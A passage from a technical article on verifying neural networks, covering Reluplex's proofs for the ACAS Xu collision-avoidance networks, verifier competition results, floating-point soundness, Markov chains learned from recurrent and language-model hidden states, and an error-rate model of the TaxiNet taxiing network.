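| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so y ≤ 1 | no |
| active | active | x = 0 and y = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 and y = 0 | no |

No case has a solution, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If y had to stay below 0.8 instead, the first case would have solutions such as x = 0.9, and the verifier would return one as a counterexample.

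In larger networks, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can decide each case, but the number of cases doubles with every unit. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex (the name combines "ReLU" and "simplex") therefore delays splitting as long as possible. It starts from values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. To find an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1, it first sets every variable to 0, which makes y too small. It raises y to 0.5, which forces f₁ up to 0.5. Now f₁ no longer equals max(0, b₁), so it raises b₁ to 0.5, which also raises x to 0.5. Finally, b₂ becomes −0.5, which is consistent with f₂ = 0. All the constraints now hold, without any splitting.

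It splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs to that unit fail (five in the experiments). Splitting one unit can also settle others. In the example, assuming x ≥ 0 rules out a positive b₂, so the second unit needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

### What Reluplex proved

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked says that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. With the distance ρ in feet, the direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, the situation is

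1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the requirement is that some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". Reluplex searched for an input in this region where the "clear of conflict" score was less than or equal to each of the other four. There was none in any of the 42 networks to which the property applies.

The table gives the results for all ten, with the total time over all networks that produced an answer.

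| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | violated in 35, holds for 1 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | holds | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | holds | 3.5 |
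| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, last advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder, last advice "strong left": "clear" | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

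For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The specification was therefore wrong, and the networks did not need to change.

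These proofs apply to the networks with their actual weights and cover every input in the stated region. Nobody had to know what any of the 300 units responds to. Checking whether a proof applies to the next prediction only requires comparing five sensor readings with the inequalities.

However, the input regions covered by the proofs can be very small. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so the proof covers roughly the last second before they meet. By volume, the region is about one forty-millionth of the full range of inputs. None of the properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. Proving that would require combining the networks with a model of how aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

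### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a violation is easy to confirm: anyone can run the network on the offending input. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", comes out true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

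1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal n. The inputs must not take values between 0 and 1. Adding one unit per variable and requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero ensures this, because the expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between.

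A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Unless P = NP, no verifier can guarantee an answer in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take. The choice of algorithm still matters a great deal. On eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query, each of four general-purpose logic solvers answered at most two and a commercial optimiser answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

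### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The strongest verifiers now combine case splits with linear bounds. The two-unit network shows why linear bounds help. When b lies between −1 and 1, max(0, b) never exceeds (b + 1)/2, so f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the original requirement without splitting. (Bounding each activation separately by 1 would give only y ≤ 2.) The bounds form a covering abstraction of the network. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and computes tighter bounds for each part. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once.

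*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such tools performed on common hardware. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. These results settle property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes.

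| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network evidently depends less on its number of parameters than on how many units could be either active or inactive within the region in question, and how tightly the verifier can bound the network's other operations. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were violations, and no tool proved that a property held. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly, yet the winning tool failed to answer more than a third of the questions about them. The larger models behind today's chatbots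 are far beyond what these tools can verify.

### Why most questions concern small changes

Most of the competition's benchmarks test whether a network's answer stays the same, or nearly so, when a given input changes slightly. Katz and colleagues call this local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label as x to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For one ACAS Xu network and one input, they found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists at δ = 0.025. They also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

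*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in robustness to Szegedy and colleagues' discovery that imperceptible changes to the pixels could change the answers of even the most accurate image classifiers. Researchers also study robustness for practical reasons. Aircraft engineers can describe a head-on encounter with inequalities, but nobody can write inequalities for the pixel values that make up a stop sign. Researchers can instead take a photograph of a stop sign and require the network to give it the same label after small changes to the pixels. Allowing only small changes also leaves fewer units undecided, so the verifier has fewer cases to consider.

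Such a proof covers much less than the ACAS Xu proofs. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value of a pixel may change by up to one part in 255. The next photograph will almost certainly differ by more than that, so it needs its own proof. Each proof shows only that the label is stable within that range, not that it is correct.

Researchers can repeat the procedure for a whole test set. One image classifier used in the competition labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% are both correct and robust to changes of two parts in 255. For another 6.6%, it found no answer within 1,000 seconds. The 66.0% figure is proved for those 10,000 images but is an estimate for new ones, and like any test result, it applies to them only if they come from the same source.

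One exception is a benchmark of networks that certify the safety of simple control systems, where the property must hold for every state within fixed bounds. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification could not convince people the way mathematics does. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to each other, use it and find its mistakes. Nobody does this with a long, tedious proof that a program meets its specification. Reluplex's proofs of property 1 for 41 networks fit this description well, since they took about 1.5 million case splits in total.

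When nobody reads the proof, people have to trust the verifier, which is a program and may contain errors. In the 2026 competition, the organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner because they were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Reluplex had a different weakness because it calculated with rounded numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its tables if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

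The usual reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that people do not need to read the proof if they can read a small program that checks it. For each case, the verifier can record how the constraints combine into a contradiction. In the first case of the two-unit example, y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.2 together give 1.2 ≤ 1. For linear constraints, such a combination exists whenever a case has no solution. The checker only has to redo the additions in exact arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing. It does not matter how the verifier found the proof, or whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

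The competition does not yet work this way, though Ladner and colleagues describe proofs from the verifiers as a longer-term goal. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, but a tool that reports that a property holds gets full marks unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT took first place after reporting that the property held for all 200 questions, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have been right, but a wrong answer would probably have gone unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

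Checkable proofs may also be very long. A violation always has a short certificate, the input that causes it, but most computer scientists expect that some true properties have no short proof. General proof assistants such as Lean have small, trusted checkers, but they are not built for objects this large. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing down a network in one may crash it.

A checker can assure people that a property holds without helping them understand the network. People still have to discuss the property, which is feasible for ACAS Xu because each property fits on a few lines. People decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, which is the kind of scrutiny De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought was missing.

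### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

A proof checker does not answer Fetzer's objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof concerns an abstract program and not the machine that runs it. The objection applies to verified networks because most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

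Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a correct bound on the real-valued network need not hold for the network that actually runs. Many verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-valued result. The deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order, depending on the hardware, the software and how many inputs it processes at once, and its result can then fall outside the bounds. Even a component as simple as the activation function SoftSign can lose a property, since it never decreases over the real numbers but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025).

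The competition's organisers ran into the same problem when they were deciding which counterexamples were genuine. They now run every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported the opposite. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

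One remedy is to fix the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule in the deployed system, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are then reliable. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to limit. Another approach is to verify the floating-point code itself, but software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

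A verifier can also require a safety margin to cover rounding error. Most units in an ACAS Xu network add up about 50 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of such a sum is at most about three millionths of the products' combined absolute size, whatever the order of addition. The verifier could carry these limits through all six layers and require the right advisory's score to be better than every other score by more than the total possible error. For large networks the limits may become too loose to be useful, as the worst-case error bounds did for the small transformer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates that rely on how fast a network's output can change.

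Fetzer is right that none of these remedies turns a proof into a guarantee about a physical machine, since the processor might not follow the rules of its own arithmetic. But they let a proof assume that the processor follows those rules, which engineers can test separately from the network, instead of assuming that the computer calculates with real numbers, which is known to be false.

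## Recurrent networks turned into Markov chains learned from their runs

Reluplex works on networks that take an input of fixed size and process it once. Speech and text arrive in sequences of any length, and recurrent networks handle these by reading one item at a time. After each item, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden vector, which is all it retains of the sequence so far. If s is the hidden vector, x the next item and y the output, then

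(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ), with s₀ = 0

where the function f, with its trained weights, is the same at every step. A verifier could make one copy of the network for each item and treat the copies as one long feedforward network, but every sequence length would then need its own proof. The formula suggests a different approach, because it already describes a state-transition system whose states are the hidden vectors. The difficulty is their number. A vector of 128 numbers at 32 bits each, the size in a small image classifier discussed below, can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms.

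### From hidden vectors to a Markov chain

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, built a much smaller model of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. DeepSpeech's recurrent network has a hidden vector with 2,048 components. They ran the trained network on a random fifth of its training recordings and stored every hidden vector, about 90 billion numbers. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these vectors vary most, and kept the first three. They cut each direction into equal intervals, which divides the space into box-shaped cells, and treated all the hidden vectors in a cell as one state. The hidden vectors fell in 553 of the 1,000 cells with 10 intervals per direction, and in 263,106 of the million cells with 100.

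The last step is to count the recorded moves between cells and divide each count by the total number of moves out of the starting cell. *DeepCruiser* kept separate counts for each group of similar inputs, which produced an MDP that leaves the choice of the next input open. A year later, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues) counted moves without separating them by input and obtained an ordinary DTMC.

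The network is deterministic, so the probabilities in such a chain reflect which inputs tended to come next in the training data and how the hidden vectors were spread within each cell. Both can change when the network processes speech from new speakers.

As a small example with invented counts, suppose PCA leaves a single direction, divided into "low", "middle" and "high", and there are 100 training sequences of four items each. In 80 of them the hidden value goes low, middle, high, middle, low. In the other 20 it goes low, middle, low, middle, low. The totals for each move are as follows.

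| From | to low | to middle | to high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| middle | 120 | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| high | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the chain's transition probabilities. The chain always moves from "low" or "high" to "middle". It moves from "middle" to "high" with probability 0.4 and to "low" with probability 0.6.

### Finding bad inputs with the chain

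Du and colleagues used their chains to test networks and to detect adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, but did not model-check them. To judge a recording, they had a text-to-speech program read out the network's transcript, then compared the cells that the network visited on the two recordings. If the transcript was right, the overlap should be large. They compared the moves between cells in the same way. The table shows how well this separated adversarial from normal recordings on an older version of DeepSpeech, for grids in three directions. The score is the chance that a random adversarial recording looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

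| Intervals per direction | Cells visited in training | Distinct moves | Score using cells | Score using moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 107 | 1,416 | 69% | 85% |
| 10 | 595 | 13,643 | 89% | 85% |
| 20 | 3,811 | 179,925 | 85% | 50% |
| 40 | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | 50% | 50% |

Detection fails on the finest grids, presumably because even two normal recordings of the same sentence then share hardly any cells. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the best score was 97%.

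The cells also helped find errors. Starting from 100 correctly classified images of digits, a program altered the images at random and kept those that led the network into new cells. In six hours it found 87,596 misclassified images for one network, compared with 2,219 for random alteration without this guidance. For another network, it found 69,777 with guidance and 19,738 without.

These results are useful, but they provide little evidence about the chain's probabilities. The overlap measure and the search for new cells both use only which cells and moves occurred. A set of cells can distinguish inputs well even if the transition probabilities between them are badly wrong.

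### Two hidden vectors in one cell

Suppose that "high" in the invented example stands for an error, and that a verifier wants the probability of reaching it within two steps. The chain moves from "low" to "middle" with certainty and then to "high" with probability 0.4, so it gives a probability of 0.4. But 80 of the 100 recorded sequences reached "high" in two steps. The chain's estimate is half the frequency in the runs it was learned from, and adding more runs of the same kind would not correct it.

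This happens because "middle" contains hidden vectors with different futures. Most of those on the way up go on to "high", and all of those on the way down go to "low". The two groups differ in some component that PCA or the grid discarded, so the Markov assumption fails: the next cell depends on more than the present one. The chain uses only the present cell and therefore averages over both groups. It still reproduces the share of runs that end in each outcome if the modeller records complete runs and gives each outcome its own final state.

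Smaller cells reduce the error. If we split "middle" according to where the run came from, 80 of the 120 visits from "low" lead to "high", and the chain's estimate rises to 0.67. This is still below the correct value of 0.8 because a second visit from "low" never leads to "high", and the chain uses the same state for first and second visits.

Smaller cells also need more data. As *DeepSeer* (2023) points out, dividing each of k directions into m intervals makes mᵏ cells. The finest grid in *DeepStellar* had 40 intervals in six directions, or 4.1 billion cells, of which the speech recordings visited 15.8 million. There were 38.3 million distinct moves between them, about 2.4 per visited cell. One of the digit classifiers had only 1.1 moves per visited cell, so most cells had a single recorded successor. The chain assigns that successor probability 1, so it reproduces its training data and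 can predict very little.

Researchers have tried to choose the states better. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not the output depends on them, so *DeepCover* (2024) also tries a method that keeps the directions that best separate the network's answers. *DeepSeer* replaces the grid with clusters of similar vectors, partly because new vectors can fall outside the grid. It cites earlier work in which predictions from abstracted states matched the network's on 97% of test data. That is good enough for explaining a network to its developers, but disagreement on 3% of inputs is too much for a requirement such as an error probability below 0.01.

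Du and colleagues describe their model as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour. This is correct, since every recorded run is a path in the chain, but the chain does not cover all of the network's possible behaviour. In their tests, altered images of digits led the network into cells that no training image had visited. The chain has no states for those cells, so no proof about the chain can apply to these runs.

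### Checking fairness on a learned chain

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, did run a model checker on chains they had learned from networks. The property requires a network to treat groups of people about equally:

|P(Y = l | F = fᵢ) − P(Y = l | F = fⱼ)| ≤ ξ

Here Y is the prediction, F is a protected feature such as gender or race, and the inequality must hold for every prediction l and every pair of groups. The tolerance ξ was 0.1, so the probability that a network predicts a high income, for example, may differ by at most 10 percentage points between men and women. The logic cannot express a difference between two probabilities, so the model checker computes the probability of reaching the prediction's state from each group's state, and the program then subtracts one probability from the other.

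To learn the chain, the program feeds random inputs to the network and counts moves until it has enough visits to every state. What counts as enough comes from a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Let A be the true matrix of transition probabilities, B the estimated one, and γ(A, ψ) the probability that a chain with matrix A satisfies a property ψ. Then

P( |γ(A, ψ) − γ(B, ψ)| > ε ) ≤ δ

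The estimate is "approximately" correct, to within ε, and "probably" so, with a chance of at most δ that the sample was misleading. Sun and colleagues state this for every property in computation tree logic, which PCTL extends with probabilities. They set ε to 0.005 and δ to 0.05. Each fairness check compares two such estimates, so they claim an accuracy of 0.01 for the difference, with 90% confidence.

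They tested three feedforward networks, trained on census, credit and bank-marketing data, and one recurrent network that labels online comments as toxic or not.

| Training data | Protected feature | Sampled runs | Largest difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | race | 12,500 | 0.0588 | pass |
| Census income | age | 23,500 | 0.0498 | pass |
| Census income | gender | 2,850 | 0.0313 | pass |
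| German credit | age | 22,750 | 0.1683 | fail |
| German credit | gender | 2,850 | 0.0274 | pass |
| Bank marketing | age | 27,200 | 0.0156 | pass |
| Jigsaw comments | religion | 35,250 | 0.0756 | pass |
| Jigsaw comments | race | 30,550 | 0.0007 | pass |

The checks took under seven seconds for each feedforward network and about half an hour for the recurrent one. Sun and colleagues then used chains with additional states to find the neurons that contributed most to the unfairness, and adjusted those neurons' weights. In the credit network, this reduced the difference between age groups from 0.168 to 0.113, still above the limit, and accuracy fell from 100% to 94.5%.

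### From the fairness chain back to the network

In these eight checks, the chains contain only a start state, the groups and the predictions. Every run has two steps, so the chain loses no hidden history. But a chain like this is just a table of how often each group received each prediction. The model checker returns the frequencies that went in, so counting would have given the same result.

The guarantee is also weaker than stated. For gender in the census network, 2,850 random inputs contain about 1,425 women, 84.8% of whom got the prediction 1 (high income). The usual 95% margin for a sample of that size is 0.019, nearly four times the promised 0.005. Reaching 0.005 would take about 20,000 women. The error seems to come from the sample-size formula, which as printed uses the transition whose probability is furthest from one half, although estimates are least certain near one half. Every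 chain includes moves that never happen, such as from "female" to "male", and their estimated probability of 0 lowers the requirement to about 1,400 visits per state. With the transition closest to one half, it would be about 55,000. The claimed accuracy therefore doesn't hold, though the verdicts are probably unaffected because most of the differences are well away from 0.1.

A more serious problem for applying the result is that Sun and colleagues drew each feature of the census, credit and bank inputs at random from its full range, independently of the others. The network predicted a high income for about 85% of the resulting "people", whereas about a quarter of the people in the census data have one. Independent sampling also removes any link between gender and occupation. A network that ignores gender but predicts lower incomes for occupations held mostly by women would pass this check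 and still treat real men and women very differently. The method can sample from the actual distribution if a user supplies it. For comments, the program replaced random words in real examples with synonyms, which stays closer to actual use.

The choice of groups can also affect the result. When Sun and colleagues compared their method with two other tools, they sorted ages into only two groups and used a different threshold, and the credit network passed.

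The Markov assumption starts to matter when the chain includes hidden states, which it must to explain anything about the network. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for loans, and a network grants them to 90% of the men and 50% of the women. If the hidden vectors of all applicants fall into one cell, 70% of runs from that cell lead to a loan. The chain therefore gives both men and women a probability of 0.7, and the model checker reports a difference of zero. More samples only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. The PAC guarantee doesn't help either, because it compares the estimated matrix with the true one, where the entry is also 0.7. Neither matrix captures the fact that the network's next step depends on more than the cell.

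Sun and colleagues illustrate their method on the comment network with a chain of this kind, in which runs pass through two groups of a hidden unit's values. The largest difference between races is 0.025 in this chain and 0.0007 in the table. The two chains group the races differently, so the gap may have other causes, but readers would want to know which figure describes the network.

Recurrent networks also produce chains with loops, where small estimation errors can grow. If the system leaves a state only once in 500 visits, and half of those exits lead to an error, then 1,400 visits would include about three exits, too few to show whether the probability of ending in the error is 0.5 or 0.2. The theorem that Sun and colleagues build on includes an extra factor for a chain's "conditioning". They drop it as a correction for a smoothing technique they don't use, but the example suggests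 that chains with loops need it. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reports a related finding by Daca and colleagues, that statistical guarantees about a Markov chain require some prior information about it, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability, which is unknown for a chain learned from a network.

### Comparing a recurrent network with an automaton

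Since sampling leaves these doubts, a proof that the small model and the network agree would be better. Researchers have extracted small models from recurrent networks since the 1990s, usually finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. Omlin and Giles divided the hidden space into a grid in 1996, much as *DeepCruiser* did later. Others clustered the hidden vectors. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata using queries and counterexamples, splitting a state when its hidden vectors had to be separated.

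*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the ultimate aim as a compiler that translates recurrent networks into finite-state machines. Checking the compiler's output would require deciding whether the machine is equivalent to the network. A fast algorithm can decide this for two deterministic automata. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered recurrent networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that assign a weight to every possible string, as a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give all strings the same weight. It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between them in general. For a finite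 set of strings, equivalence is decidable but takes exponential time in the worst case.

They also show that an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that a network and an automaton give to the same string, provided the network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to one. Listing strings until their combined probability is at least 0.999 in both models leaves no string with a probability above 0.001 in either, so only the listed strings need checking. The list may be extremely long, and even over a finite set of strings the problem is NP-hard. The largest difference is also a weak measure for this purpose, because in a language with billions of sentences, two models can differ by less than 0.001 on every one and still disagree completely about which sentences are likely.

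The undecidability result concerns networks that calculate with exact numbers, which can store unlimited information in a single component. A deployed network has finitely many hidden vectors, so comparison is possible in principle, though hardly in practice when there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them. The result also does not rule out a proof for one particular network, just as NP-completeness did not prevent Reluplex from verifying ACAS Xu. But it means there can be no general check to run at the end of an extraction, so the modeller has to argue for each chain separately.

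### A model as a hypothesis about the program

The philosophers Nicola Angius and Guglielmo Tamburrini hold that this is normal in model checking. They compare state-transition systems to models in the empirical sciences, which fits the description of such systems as hypotheses that testers must check against the program's runs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the modeller forms the hypothesis by reading the program's code.

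A chain built by counting transitions in a set of runs will match the one-step frequencies in those runs however bad it is, as the invented example does, so that match cannot serve as a test. The modeller has to hold some runs back for testing, or test something the counting did not fix, such as how often the system is in a given state two steps later.

A more important difference is why transitions are missing from the model. Code that rules out a transition gives a reason to think it will never happen, whereas a transition's absence from the recordings shows only that it did not occur in those runs. A proof about the learned chain covers every path in the chain, but only testing supports the claim that there are no other paths. Dijkstra's complaint that testing cannot establish the absence of bugs therefore applies to anything proved about the chain.

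Learned chains are also harder to refute and to repair. A single run can show that a supposedly impossible move is possible, but refuting a probability of 0.2 takes many runs. Even then, the modeller can't look up a faulty line of code. The cells may be too coarse, the sample too small, or the inputs different from before, and each problem needs a different correction.

In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) learn Markov chains from the logs of systems such as a water-treatment plant, whose 25 sensors and 26 software variables make it impractical to write a model by hand. At first, the chain's states record only whether the bad condition in the property holds. If model checking shows that the chain violates the property, they use a statistical test on the logs to decide whether the violation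 is genuine. If it isn't, they use a classifier to draw a new distinction between states and learn the chain again. If the chain satisfies the property, they conclude that "the property is verified if the model is correct", a condition that the quotation marks in their title also suggest. They leave it to experts or further tests to establish whether the model is correct.

The method checks a reported violation against the system's behaviour but has no comparable check for a reported success, even though people will rely on the system when success is reported. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier empirical study in which results from learned models differed significantly from the true ones.

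### Chains from the hidden states of language models

Most language models are now transformers, and researchers have applied the method to them too. *LUNA* (2023) builds abstract state models of language models to detect abnormal outputs, including hallucinations (confident false statements). *PoLLMgraph* (2024) also aims to detect hallucinations, using ordinary and hidden Markov models over clusters of internal states. In a hidden Markov model, the clusters are evidence about an underlying state that is not directly observed. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups the steps of a model's written reasoning into latent states and counts the transitions between them. Some of these states occur mostly at the start of a solution and others mostly at the end.

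In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained for reasoning. They split each written solution into sentences and recorded the activations of one layer at the end of each sentence. They used a small encoder to compress these activations so that neighbouring sentences ended up close together. They then fitted a model, usually with three to six states, in which the states follow a Markov chain and each state has its own linear rule for how the compressed activations change.

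A state here is a rule of motion, no longer a region of space. This suits the problem in the invented example, because "middle" on the way up and "middle" on the way down could belong to different states even though they occupy the same place. In the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, consecutive sentences were in the same state 82% of the time, compared with 70% in the original. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, there was practically no change.

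Unlike Du and colleagues, Harrasse and colleagues tested the Markov assumption. If it holds, applying the one-step probabilities twice should give the observed two-step frequencies. (In the invented example, the chain predicts that 40% of moves from "low" lead to "high" one step later, but the runs show 67%.) The match was considerably closer for the reasoning models than for sequences in random order. Chains with one step of memory also scored better than chains with two in the large majority of cases, on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The results of the two-step test were more mixed for the original models.

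This is better evidence than most such chains have, but it is still limited. Doing better than a shuffled sequence is a weak test, and a criterion that penalises parameters will favour the simpler chain whenever data are scarce. A chain with longer memory has many more probabilities to estimate. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the model checker of that name, sorts reasoning steps into four categories and lets the next step depend on several before it. One step of memory needs four rows of probabilities, two steps need 16 and three need 64.

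*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes requiring such tests before a chain is used at all. It fits Markov chains to the recorded actions of AI agents, such as planning steps and tool calls. For each chain, it requires a test of how much memory the chain needs, a check of how long runs take to reach their outcomes, and an uncertainty analysis.

Transformers pose a difficulty that recurrent networks do not. A recurrent network's hidden vector contains everything that can influence its later outputs, so sufficiently fine cells would in principle restore the Markov property. A transformer's attention heads use all the earlier words at every step, so the activations of one layer at the end of a sentence only partly determine the next sentence. A chain built on those activations can leave out earlier information that the model uses, however finely one divides the states.

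## An aircraft-taxiing network replaced by its measured error rates

A modeller can also ignore a network's hidden states and count only how often its answers are wrong. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) does this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps steer aircraft along airport taxiways. TaxiNet receives a colour photograph from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance in metres from the taxiway's centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and that line (the heading error). A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another photograph.

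An aircraft can recover from a single wrong turn, but several in the same direction will take it off the taxiway. A verifier therefore has to analyse the whole control loop, and the camera is the hardest part to describe. A TaxiNet photograph has 216,000 colour values, while an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. Nobody can specify which photographs the camera might take from a given position in every kind of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing both the camera and the network with a single table of measured error rates.

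### From test images to error rates

They first divided positions and headings into bands. Positions up to 8 metres on either side of the centre line fall into five bands of 3.2 metres each. A heading counts as straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise as left or right. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course is in an error state.

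Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. For each true band, the researchers counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each of the possible bands. Machine-learning engineers call the result a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading, with each count also given as a share of its row:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
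| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The shares serve as the model's probabilities. TaxiNet itself is deterministic, so these probabilities reflect differences in light, weather and camera condition among the photographs in each band.

TaxiNet put 70% of the images in the correct heading band. It recognised 96% of left headings but only 52% of right ones, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the camera's position on the aircraft. The size of the table depends only on the number of bands, so the method works for a network of any size, without access to its weights.

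### The loop as a Markov chain

The researchers made a second table for position and combined both tables with their own simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). At each step, the DTMC draws an estimated position from one table and an estimated heading from the other. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next true position and heading.

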